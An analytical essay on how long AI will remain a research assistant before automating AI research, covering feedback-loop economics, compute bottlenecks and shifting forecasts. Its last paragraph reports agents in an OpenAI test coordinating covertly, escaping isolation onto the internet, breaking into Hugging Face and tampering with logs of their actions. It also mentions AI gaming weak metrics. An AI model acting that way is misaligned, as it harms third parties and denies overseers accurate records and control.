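Here A is software quality and E is the research workforce. β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, λ measures how much output grows with the workforce, and r = λ/β. If E grows in proportion to A, each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The simpler formula above is the case where λ = 1.

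Averaged over the three areas, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, progress would be ten times faster than today after about 17 months.

The value of λ looks too high. It implies that doubling the workforce would raise its output about 2.6 times, although Chan and colleagues list duplicated effort as a reason that each extra researcher adds less. With the same r but λ = 1, the tenfold speedup would take about 23 months instead of 17. The delay is modest, so the conclusion depends much more on r than on λ.

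The evidence for r has worse problems. The number of copies a company can run depends on how much computing power each copy needs to run, but the existing estimates measure how much is needed for training. Computing power also grew rapidly over the same years, so some of the gains credited to researchers may have come from that growth, which would make the estimates of r too high. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by the number of people publishing papers in a field, which depends on where they drew the field's boundary. Economists have mostly tested such models on growth of a few per cent a year, far slower than anything in the table.

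Other errors would make estimates of r too low. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which have been large. They also treat a more capable researcher as equivalent to several less capable ones, even though an exceptional researcher may do work that no number of mediocre ones could. Based on the data, r is somewhat more likely than not to be above 1, but the data are much too weak to support a date.

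The calculation also leaves out the need for computing power to run experiments, which is the main argument for a long period. It leaves out training time for each new model as well. Some training runs take three months or more, and if every improvement required a new one, doublings could not keep getting shorter. Eth and Davidson accept that training time would slow the loop but think companies could work around it, since more efficient training takes less time. Companies can also improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch.

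### How partial automation leads up to it

All of this mathematics describes how fast AI would improve under full automation, when the research-assistant period would be over or nearly over. The length of the period depends on how quickly AI takes over the work that people still do.

If AI does half the research almost instantly, while people do the rest at their old pace and nothing else holds them up, research runs twice as fast. When AI does 80% of the work, research runs five times as fast, at 90% ten times and at 95% twenty times. An extra five percentage points adds little at 50% but doubles the speed at 90%. Someone can therefore accept that AI has only doubled the pace of progress so far and still expect a much bigger change within a year.

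The same arithmetic supports caution. If people remain necessary for a tenth of the work, research can't run more than ten times as fast, however capable AI becomes at the rest. The last tenth may also be the hardest to automate. Chan and colleagues say there is no good evidence on which tasks will remain difficult or how much they would slow research. They cite a 2026 model by Davidson and others in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research overcomes such obstacles, but the model shows only that this is possible.

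Kokotajlo and Lifland's 2025 forecast of about four months from superhuman coder to SAR was an attempt to put numbers on this stage. Their estimate of how long people would need without AI help combined four cases:

| What the superhuman coder lacks | Probability | Time for people working without AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing | 15% | None |
| Suitable training exercises, no more expensive than those for coding | 25% | 2 years |
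| Suitable training exercises, but much more expensive ones | 30% | About 5 years |
| A scientific advance, such as learning from fewer examples | 30% | About 5 years |

Kokotajlo and Lifland imagined exercises such as predicting an experiment's result before it runs, or picking the most promising research breakthroughs of the past six months. They estimated that even the hardest cases would take only about five years, partly because game-playing AI had overcome similar obstacles in about a decade. The four-month figure is only as reliable as these guesses and their guesses about how much AI would speed up the work. The published forecast includes a note that it relies heavily on intuition.

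### Why they think full automation is close

Clark's evidence is mostly benchmark results. On SWE-Bench, which asks AI to fix real faults in software, success rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9%. On CORE-Bench, which asks it to reproduce the results of research papers, the best score reached 95.5%. The top score on MLE-Bench, which uses machine-learning competitions, rose from 16.9% to 64.4%. Progress was weaker on PostTrainBench, where AI tries to improve another model by training it further. The best systems scored about half as high as versions that people had made.

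Clark argues that most AI research is "meat and potatoes" engineering (making systems bigger, finding faults and adjusting settings) and that AI is already good at it. Clark also says AI has not yet come up with anything as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The benchmarks are strong evidence that an AC is near but weaker evidence about a SAR, because in each a person has already chosen the problem and decided what counts as success. The AI researcher Herbie Bradley makes a similar objection in The Decoder, expecting models to take over junior researchers' work but not the planning of a long research programme.

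Patel answers this kind of objection with examples from mathematics. In 2024 the best models could barely solve high-school competition problems. In 2025 AI won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in the autumn of 2026 it solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel accepts the philosopher Toby Ord's point that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful new questions in mathematics, but replies that AI solved such an important problem without this ability.

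Patel then argues that the missing ability matters even less in AI research. Mathematicians want understanding as well as proofs, but AI companies mainly want training methods that produce better models, and they can often measure whether a method works. Patel gives the transformer as an example. Its main ingredient, a technique called attention, was known before the transformer appeared in 2017, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. AI is already very good at trying many combinations of known ideas.

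The comparison is persuasive for well-defined problems, but someone still has to choose what to measure. Cindy Wu, a critic, told Patel that choosing the measure is most of the work, because AI can find ways to score well on a bad one without becoming more capable. Patel replies in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game.

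Wu also argued that producing good training data is hard to automate. Patel replied with a study, done with a student at Princeton, that compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs did, and most of the improvement in data came from better filtering and AI-generated text. Machine-learning researchers can do this work without being experts in other fields, so an AI that was good only at machine learning might be able to do it too.

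This weakens Wu's objection about data more than the one about measures. How well a model predicts unseen text can be measured quickly and precisely, but it captures only part of what makes a model useful. Broader tests are slower, and companies may have to replace them as models learn to do well on them. AI could speed up research a great deal while people kept choosing the measures, so faster research would not necessarily shorten the research-assistant period.

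Christiano reaches a similar conclusion with more explicit reservations. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports a lecture in which he said that machine learning is "messier" than mathematics and depends more on computing power, but also attracts much more money and attention. He sees no evidence that progress will slow within four years. According to thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he said in the interview that he had recently changed his view because of AI's performance in mathematics and computer science and METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. His past forecasts had also underestimated the pace of progress: "things have moved way faster than I anticipated".

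The one-in-three figure doesn't seem to come from a calculation. In the lectures that *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Wiblin, 2026) introduces, Christiano said that no quantitative model gives the probability of an AI takeover and that any number is someone's subjective opinion. The same presumably applies to the chance of superintelligence within a year. The figure is a considered judgement from someone who has worked on these questions for a long time, but others can't check the steps that led to it.

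### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project publishes the steps behind its forecasts, which makes them easier to examine. The first was *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 that describes the arrival of superintelligence month by month. In the scenario, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in August. The accompanying forecast assumed the March date. Its 80% range for the SAR ran from March 2027 to March 2028, and for artificial superintelligence from June 2027 to beyond 2100.

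According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median forecast for an intelligence explosion had already moved to 2028 when the scenario came out. He still thought 2027 was the single most likely year. Other members of the team had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Readers often mistook 2027 for the team's median.

The team has changed its model and its dates several times since then:

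| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | AC | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 |

The last row is the most striking because a SAR is a harder milestone than an AC. In August, Lifland thought AI probably would not automate coding before 2030. Three months later, he expected it to outdo the best researchers in 2027.

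Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain the April change in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. New models had kept up the fast growth in time horizons seen since 2024, so Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and Lifland cut it to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon needed for an AC from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Unlike the new doubling times, which came from measurements, this was a judgement about what an AC requires, and it alone removed more than one and a half doublings from the growth still needed.

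By August the team wanted a method that relied less on time horizons, because nobody knows what time horizon an AC would need. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, preferred coding uplift. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they assumed that the amount above 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 at the time, that the excess doubled every 5 months, and that an AC would correspond to an uplift of 20. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

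5 × log₂(19/1) ≈ 21 months

and gives an AC in May 2028. Time horizons, uplift and company revenue gave fairly similar dates when the team used each in turn in its full model, and the authors found this somewhat encouraging.

The uplift calculation is clear but sensitive to the starting value. Kokotajlo considered 1.04 a rough lower bound for uplift, based on a METR study whose participants probably gained less from AI than most people do. With that starting value, the calculation gives spring 2030. An April survey of Anthropic staff averaged 4, which gives September 2027. The three estimates of how useful AI already was in mid-2026 produce dates that span more than two and a half years.

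### The November update

In November METR published its assessment of Anthropic, which Lifland and colleagues called the biggest reason for their new forecast. They worked out that AI was progressing about 1.7 times faster than it otherwise would, which was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August even Kokotajlo, who had the most aggressive forecast, had put the chance of a figure that high by November at less than 4%.

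The team now thinks a SAR will probably arrive in 2027 and gives a 35% to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Later that month, in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Kokotajlo called full automation of AI research "slightly more likely than not in 2027". The update compares several ways of estimating when a SAR will arrive:

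| Method | Date of the SAR |
|---|---|
| Recent improvement in research judgement continues in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift reported by researchers keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| AI keeps taking over Anthropic's research tasks at the recent rate | Late 2027 |
| Each gain in models' general ability brings a growing amount of extra uplift | July or December 2027 |
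| Davidson's simple model of the feedback loop | Some time in 2027 |
| The AI Futures Model, using only simulations in which AI speeds up progress 1.7 times by November 2026 | February 2027 |

If these dates are right, the research-assistant period had between two and about twenty months left in December 2026. Most of the simple methods leave out any further speedup from automation, so their dates could be too late. Their dates could also be too early, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

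The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks. Several of them use Anthropic's data or researchers' reports of their own productivity, so an error in either would affect more than one estimate. The date from Davidson's model assumes that a software-driven explosion will happen, which is the main point in dispute. All of the methods extend trends that are at most a year or two old.

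The February date may be unreliable because Lifland and colleagues obtained it by discarding every simulation that did not match METR's result. Their model had given that result a very low probability, so the remaining simulations were unusual ones, in which AI tended to have much better research judgement already. If METR is right but the model is wrong about the cause, those simulations could be misleading about what comes next. The forecast moved later when the team also required the simulations to show a speedup of only 1.2 in May, which is closer to what seems to have happened. They looked for reasons why their model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

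### Whether to trust forecasts that keep moving

The team moved its predicted dates later during 2025 and then earlier three times in 2026. Critics say forecasts this unstable deserve little trust, particularly because each came with a detailed model.

Kokotajlo and colleagues had said in advance that they expected to revise their forecast in both directions. They reminded readers of this in the subtitle of the April update, and each update lists the evidence behind the change. Changing direction is not in itself a sign of bad forecasting. If people could predict that a forecaster's next revision would be towards a later date, the forecaster should already have made it.

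The size of the changes is harder to defend, though the method of calculation explains part of it. In the uplift method, a doubling time of 3.6 months, roughly what Anthropic's staff surveys imply, gives an AC in 15 months, while a doubling time of 7 months gives one in 30. Nobody can measure the doubling time precisely from a few noisy surveys, so a reasonable change in one estimate can move the date by a year.

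The published medians also don't show how unsure the forecasters were. In August Lifland gave a 10% chance of an AC before June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070. Kokotajlo's range was much narrower, from January 2027 to April 2030. The median of a 43-year range is not very informative, and a large shift in it is not surprising. But the team had also been confident that AI would not speed up progress this much by November, which was a mistake if METR is right.

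Another objection is that the team's measures of its own accuracy don't agree. An early review found events moving about 65% as fast as in *AI 2027*, and by August the estimate was 70% to 90%. Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and the construction of data centres. The team estimated that uplift, the measure most relevant to the argument, was only 17% of what it had predicted. The project's side replied that AI companies' revenue had since risen above the scenario's prediction. Revenue shows that customers find AI useful, but a company can sell a lot of AI without its own research going much faster.

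Months later, METR estimated that AI's effect on research was ahead of the scenario's projection. Either AI became much more useful to researchers during 2026 or some of the measurements were badly wrong. A real jump would support the new forecast, but if the measurements were wrong, the next measurement could move the dates back again. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* already argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks than these forecasts imply.

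Some people who broadly agree with the team criticise it for reacting too late and then too strongly. thezvi argues that METR's report should not have been such a surprise, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing this pace for months. thezvi puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

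The length of the period depends more on the gap between milestones than on any single date, and that gap has changed too. In April 2025 the median time from superhuman coder to SAR was four months. In August 2026 Kokotajlo's median for an AC was November 2027, and he gave a 50% chance of a SAR before 2029, which puts the two medians about a year apart. The two gaps are only roughly comparable, because the milestones differ slightly and the difference between two medians need not equal the median time between the milestones. That month the team also changed its forecasting model to include the time needed to train new AI models, which made very fast transitions less likely. So even as Kokotajlo's dates for automated coding moved closer, he seemed to expect people to keep directing the research for longer afterwards.

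## The view that the period will last for many years

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a median date of 2040 for full automation. Erdil and Kokotajlo discussed their forecasts on Patel's podcast in November 2026. They disagreed mainly about the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert. Patel summarized Kokotajlo's estimate as more than 50% and Erdil's as around 20%. In the conversation, Erdil estimated 10% to 20% over the next three years.

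The two dates probably refer to different events. Full automation usually means much more than automating AI research, so the research-assistant period could end well before 2040 even if Erdil is right. If they referred to the same event, the forecasts would imply a chance of roughly 10% a year until 2029 and about 4% a year after that. That drop would make sense for someone who expects the next few years to show whether AI can rapidly improve itself, and who thinks progress will otherwise depend on slower things such as the supply of chips.

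Erdil says the disagreement is mostly about whether the software-only feedback loop is strong enough to fit something like ten years of progress into six months, and he thinks there isn't enough evidence to give this a high probability. Kokotajlo replies that once AI research is automated, AI's remaining weaknesses, such as its need for huge amounts of data, will disappear fairly quickly. They agree that their probabilities are not hugely different and that either is high enough to require a serious plan. Erdil doesn't expect progress to stall, and predicts that by 2027 AI will beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

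### How strong the feedback loop is

In September 2026 Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction author, argued that the loop of AI improving AI would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, that is, to keep progress from slowing without more staff or chips.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give a formula that shows what such a figure depends on. The strength of the loop is the product of three numbers:

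loop strength = return to research × research productivity gained per point of AI capability × points of capability gained from better software

The loop sustains itself if the product of the three numbers is at least 1, and progress accelerates if it is above 1. The first number is r, the return to research. The other two use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On this index, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points, which makes the third number 6.5 in the units of the formula.

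With r = 1, each extra point has to raise research productivity by 1/6.5, or about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from engineers' reported uplift that the actual gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. The loop strength is then 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.59. This means that doubling software efficiency makes research about 50% more productive, rather than the required 100%.

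Naam's figure implies a much weaker loop, with a strength between 0.1 and 0.2. Doubling software efficiency would then make research only 7% to 15% more productive. OpenAI data that Naam cites in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* lead to a similar result. Token use per researcher rose 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold, so each doubling of tokens went with about 7% more experiments. If doubling software efficiency lets a company use twice as many tokens, and research output grows as slowly as the number of experiments did, the loop strength is about 0.1 × r. With r between 1.2 and 1.9, the range of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, the loop is five to nine times too weak. Naam may have combined the numbers differently, but this is one way to get a result of that size.

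The most important input is how much more productive research becomes as AI improves. It accounts for most of the difference between 0.59 and Naam's figure, and Cunningham and colleagues call it the hardest of the three to measure. Counting experiments per researcher probably understates the gain, because a better-chosen experiment counts the same as a bad one and a shortage of chips can limit how many are run. Researchers' own reports probably overstate it, and they range from between 1.4 and 2 times in METR's survey of technical workers to about 4 times at Anthropic.

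A different value for the return to research can also reverse the conclusion. The return depends on how fast software efficiency has grown compared with research effort, which Cunningham and colleagues assume tripled each year. They list several estimates of efficiency growth, and the table applies their formula to each, keeping the 9% figure.

| Yearly growth in software efficiency | What the estimate covers | r | Loop strength |
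|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Initial training of small models | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| 2.5 times | Initial training of the largest models | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| 3 times | Initial training | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| 3.5 times | All stages of development | 1.14 | 0.67 |
| 10 times | All stages of development | 2.10 | 1.23 |

On the highest estimate, the loop is already strong enough to accelerate without more staff or chips. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would make r lower. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

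Cunningham and colleagues describe their calculation as very rough and think the loop is getting stronger. In a July 2026 note for METR, two of them, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, wrote that the evidence for any particular bottleneck was not overwhelming and that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Even a loop that can't sustain itself speeds up progress. If the loop has strength s, each improvement leads to a further improvement s times as large, then another s² times as large, and so on. If staff and chips keep growing at their old rates, progress eventually runs 1/(1 − s) times as fast as it would without the loop. Naam's range gives a factor of 1.1 to 1.25, and a strength of 0.59 gives 2.4. At 2.4 times the historical pace, the four-year distance in the earlier examples would take about 20 months.

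Naam's argument is therefore better evidence against a runaway explosion than for a long research-assistant period. Naam expects extremely rapid progress compared with other technologies, and expects AI to eventually improve itself autonomously. But Naam doubts that this will lead to runaway superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough.

### What millions of AI researchers would add

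The case for a short period relies heavily on the number of AI researchers a company could run, perhaps the equivalent of 20 million. In the October article, Naam argues that running agents in parallel often finishes a job sooner but does much less to help them solve harder problems.

The size of the effect depends on how output grows with the number of researchers. If output grows with the square root of that number, doubling it takes four times as many researchers. If the exponent is 0.2 instead of 0.5, doubling output takes 32 times as many, and if it is 0.1, 1,024 times as many. Suppose a company with 2,000 human researchers gains the equivalent of 20 million, an increase of 10,000 times:

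| Exponent | Increase in research output |
|---|---|
| 1.4 (the average Chan and colleagues use) | About 400,000 times |
| 1 | 10,000 times |
| 0.5 | 100 times |
| 0.2 | 6.3 times |
| 0.1 | 2.5 times |

Naam thinks the clearest experiments with large teams of agents show even weaker returns than the bottom row. In those experiments, each tenfold increase in agents adds no more than the last. Such returns could not sustain the loop, because each doubling of software efficiency needs a fixed percentage more research than the one before.

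It is unclear how well this applies to a whole research programme. Adding agents to one hard problem may soon stop helping, but AI research includes thousands of fairly separate problems, and Naam accepts that output can grow in proportion to the number of agents when jobs are independent. The agents may also get smarter. About 10,000 agents worked at once on OpenAI's 88-hour solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, but that alone doesn't show how many were needed. Naam says there is less experimental data than one would like and that the conclusion may change.

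### The compute bottleneck

A larger problem may be that AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. Most of the computing power that companies use for research already goes on experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went on experiments and training that did not directly produce a released model, and the rest went on final training runs. If thinking takes almost no time or effort but experiments still need many chips, companies will have far more ideas than they can test.

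Economists often describe this kind of limit with a constant-elasticity formula:

Y = [aLᵖ + (1 − a)Kᵖ]^(1/p)

Y is research output, L is research labour, K is computing power for experiments, and a is the weight on labour. p measures how easily labour and computing power can replace each other. At p = 1 they are perfect substitutes, so extra labour can fully make up for missing computing power. As p falls, they become complements, each of little use without the other. Economists usually report the elasticity of substitution, which is 1/(1 − p).

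When p is negative, the term aLᵖ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so output approaches a ceiling of (1 − a)^(1/p) × K, however many AI researchers a company runs. The table starts from L = K = 1 and a = 0.5, which gives an output of 1, and then increases only labour.

| p | Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1 million times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
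| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.2 | 10 | 1,000 | No ceiling |

When p is close to zero, output can remain far below the ceiling even after a large increase in labour. At p = −0.2, a hundredfold increase in labour raises output only sixfold, although the ceiling of 32 seems high enough for an explosion. The bottom row is the limit of the formula as p approaches zero, and Greenblatt's rule for overall speed has the same form.

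The ceilings also depend on a, the weight on labour, which should be close to labour's share of research spending if a company divides its budget sensibly. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. With a = 1/3, the three ceilings fall from 2, 4 and 32 to 1.5, 2.25 and 7.6.

METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled is some evidence against the most severe version. With p = −1, a doubling would already be at or above the ceiling, so either labour and chips can replace each other more easily than p = −1 implies, or AI is also helping Anthropic get more from its chips.

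### Ways around a shortage of chips

Better judgement could make each experiment more useful. If AI chose experiments that were twice as informative, the ceiling would double, just as it would if K doubled. AI could also make experiments run faster or stop failing ones early. But people still make most of the important choices during the research-assistant period, so AI's better judgement may help least at the stage when it could most shorten the period. The bottleneck could then weaken quickly as AI approached the level of a SAR.

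Small experiments may be enough. Eth and Davidson argue that better algorithms have historically reduced the compute that experiments need, so the same chips can run more of them. If results from small models usually hold for large ones, software progress keeps easing the compute shortage.

It may not always hold. In the table of efficiency estimates above, progress was 1.5 times a year for small models and 2.5 times for the largest. This suggests that some of the most valuable improvements help only at large scale, so small experiments could miss them. It also means that some past software progress may have depended on companies training ever larger models. AI researchers working with a fixed supply of chips could not count on the same gains.

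The supply of chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and in the formula the ceiling rises in proportion to K. But the historical pace of progress already included rapid growth in computing power, so more growth at the same rate keeps the bottleneck from getting worse without adding any speed.

AI progress could speed up if the supply of chips grew faster. Cunningham and colleagues describe an economic loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI better still. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but investors pay for most of their spending. Growth could slow if companies run short of electricity or capital. *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, a sceptical economist's blog post, argues that revenue has levelled off far below what current spending requires, which raises fears of large spending cuts. A fall in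 investment would lengthen the period even if AI kept becoming more useful to researchers.

### Why estimates of the bottleneck disagree

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution from leading AI companies' data on staff and computing power. Their method relies on changes in relative prices. If chips get cheaper relative to researchers and companies respond by using many more chips per researcher, the two are probably good substitutes. If the mix hardly changes, they are probably complements.

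Whether labour and chips looked like substitutes or complements depended on how computing power was measured. They looked like good substitutes when all computing power was counted, because companies had greatly increased the number of chips per researcher. They looked like strong complements when the measure allowed for the growing size of leading models. In that version, what matters is how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its best model.

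The two measures can move in opposite directions. If a company's chips grow 3.3-fold a year while the computing power needed to train a leading model grows 4.5-fold, the company can run about a quarter fewer full-size experiments each year. Meanwhile, an experiment on a model of fixed size gets cheaper. Which measure is right depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small models. Staff numbers and chip prices don't show whether they can. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

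Past data are also a poor guide to the effects of very large changes in labour. In the formula with a = 0.5, if a company doubles its researchers and keeps its chips fixed, output rises by 33% when p = −1, 40% when p = −0.2 and 41% when p = 0. Noisy data could easily hide these differences, but a hundred times the labour would multiply output by 2, 6 and 10 respectively.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give research teams random amounts of labour and computing power, possibly using AI labour because it is cheaper. They also suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. The answers would be useful, but since they concern only a doubling, they would have to be very precise to show how high the ceiling is. We would learn more from an experiment that increased AI labour a hundredfold.

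Cunningham and colleagues would rather measure directly how much each gain in capability speeds up research than estimate the whole formula, because they think nobody understands well enough how AI and human researchers differ. This avoids choosing between Whitfill and Wu's two measures, but it describes the loop only as it is now. Chips could still become the bottleneck later, after labour has grown much more.

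### Ideas that get harder to find

Even with enough chips, each improvement may need more research than the last. Studies of industries from agriculture to semiconductors have found that steady progress takes more and more research. AI could follow the same pattern and still improve quickly if companies keep increasing their research budgets.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that AI progress has sped up but that each unit of progress takes more resources than before, according to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a blog post that summarises their work. Their model suggests that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Naam writes in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that they attribute much of the recent acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs, though their analysis doesn't settle how much came from AI. METR disagrees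 in the case of Anthropic, where it thinks AI caused most of the speedup.

This disagreement matters for estimating how long the period will last. Spending can't keep growing several-fold a year for very long, and an acceleration that depends on spending will fade when that growth slows, while one that comes from AI could continue.

Forecasters who expect a strong loop usually reply that r is probably above 1, but the evidence comes from a few narrow fields. MacAskill and Moorhouse, for example, relied on estimates for image recognition (covering ten years), how quickly AI learns from trial and error (covering four years), and two kinds of mathematical software. Each field has a clear goal and an agreed way to measure progress, whereas companies developing general AI have to improve many abilities at once and can't measure some of them well. A few years of data may also come mostly from early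 in a field's history, when improvements were easiest to find.

These are good reasons to distrust the estimates, but they don't show that r is below 1. A narrow field may have fewer possible improvements, so researchers could use them up sooner than in general AI. Data on general models are no clearer. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. If research effort tripled each year, r would be about 0.85. But matching an old model on predicting text leaves out most of what newer models can do, so 0.85 could well be too low.

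*Lossy self-improvement* makes a less mathematical argument for diminishing returns. It predicts that as companies add more agents and computing power, more of the effort will be lost to repetition and friction. It also cites Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's "complexity brake", the idea that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. Both effects are plausible, but without numbers we can't tell whether they would slow research by a tenth or by a factor of ten.

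### Other bottlenecks

AI may speed up some parts of model development much more than others. Suppose a company uses half its training compute on each of two processes, and AI makes one of them 100 times more efficient. The company still needs 50.5% of the original compute, so overall efficiency doesn't quite double. Some processes also have a natural limit: a program that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can't become more than twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to cause "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until the parts that AI has not improved hold it back. Forecasters could mistake such a spurt for the start of an explosion.

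Data may be one of those parts. AI can produce its own training data when answers are easy to check, as in mathematics and coding, but Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* argues that AI will probably need a new approach before it can learn efficiently from few examples. If finding one takes a decade, AI could remain an excellent programmer with mediocre judgement until then. Kokotajlo expects automated researchers to find it quickly, which is possible only if they can do most of the work without already having the missing skill.

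Long training runs would also slow the loop, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* derives a more general limit from such delays. Growth can't approach infinity at a fixed date unless the time per round of the loop rapidly approaches zero. A minimum time per round therefore rules out the most extreme forecasts. It doesn't rule out a short research-assistant period, because progress could still be faster than exponential if the gains from each round kept growing.

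Economists who write about bottlenecks often have more than AI research in mind. In Mounk's interview *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, Garicano says that AI could invent any number of cancer drugs, but clinical trials and regulatory approval would still take years. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, consider economic growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years and think 4% to 5% is more reasonable. But they also think an explosion in AI's abilities is already under way. Their argument implies that the economy will adapt to AI slowly, which could be true even if AI outdid the best AI researchers next year.

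In the post on intelligence, the economist similarly doubts that progress in mathematics and coding will carry over to most other jobs. That is a good reason to expect a long period if the period ends at TED-AI, but a weaker one if it ends at a SAR.

### How long the period would be

To see how a bottleneck affects the length of the period, suppose research effort has been tripling every year. AI then multiplies it by u all at once, but a shortage of chips prevents any further gain from AI. Effort keeps tripling each year from the higher level as companies add more chips.

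Reaching the point that the field would have reached after G years at its historical pace takes 3ᴳ times as much total research as people have done so far. After t years at the higher level, the total is 1 + u(3ᵗ − 1) times today's. Setting the two equal gives the length of the period:

3ᴳ = 1 + u(3ᵗ − 1)

Because ideas get harder to find, permanently doubling research effort eventually puts the field only about seven and a half months ahead of where it would have been, and a tenfold increase puts it about two years ahead.

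The table uses distances of 4 and 10 years, which are the middle and top of Kokotajlo and Lifland's range for the step from coder to researcher. It also shows what happens if research effort only doubles each year from now on because money, electricity or chips become harder to get.

| AI's increase in research effort | G = 4, effort triples yearly | G = 4, effort doubles yearly | G = 10, effort triples yearly | G = 10, effort doubles yearly |
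|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 years | 5.7 years | 10.0 years | 15.2 years |
| 2 times (ceiling at p = −1) | 3.4 years | 4.7 years | 9.4 years | 14.2 years |
| 4 times (ceiling at p = −0.5) | 2.8 years | 3.8 years | 8.7 years | 13.2 years |
| 32 times (ceiling at p = −0.2) | 1.1 years | 1.4 years | 6.8 years | 10.2 years |

These estimates of the time left are probably somewhat too long, because AI would keep finding ways to make experiments cheaper, which would raise the ceiling. If staff and chips kept growing as before, a feedback loop with a strength of 0.59, once at full speed, would produce ten years of progress at the historical rate in a little over four years. With Naam's much weaker loop, the same progress would take eight or nine years.

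A severe compute bottleneck therefore doesn't make the period very long by itself. If the distance is four years, the period ends within about six years in every case in the table. It lasts more than a decade only if AI is much further from good research judgement than Kokotajlo and Lifland's median implies, and in most cases growth in research effort also has to slow. Erdil's median date is about 13 years away, which is close to the results for the bottleneck cases where the distance is ten years and effort only doubles each year.

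People who take the feedback loop seriously have sometimes forecast long transitions too. *The AI explosion might never happen* reports an earlier forecast by Davidson of the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. The median was 2.9 years, with an 80% range from 0.8 to 12.5 years. The top of that range would be long enough for most of the slow cases in the table, although the transition Davidson forecast isn't the same as the research-assistant period.

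## The view that companies and governments can decide the length

A third group of forecasters thinks the period has no natural length, because companies choose what to train and governments choose what to allow. The other two groups, which expect a short period and a long one, mostly assume that companies will keep improving AI as fast as they can. Members of the third group can agree with Kokotajlo or with Erdil about how much research remains, but they think people can control how fast it gets done.

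The most prominent of them is Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In September he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. One reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The other was an incident at OpenAI involving about 1,200 agents that were taking cybersecurity tests and were supposed to be isolated from one another. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

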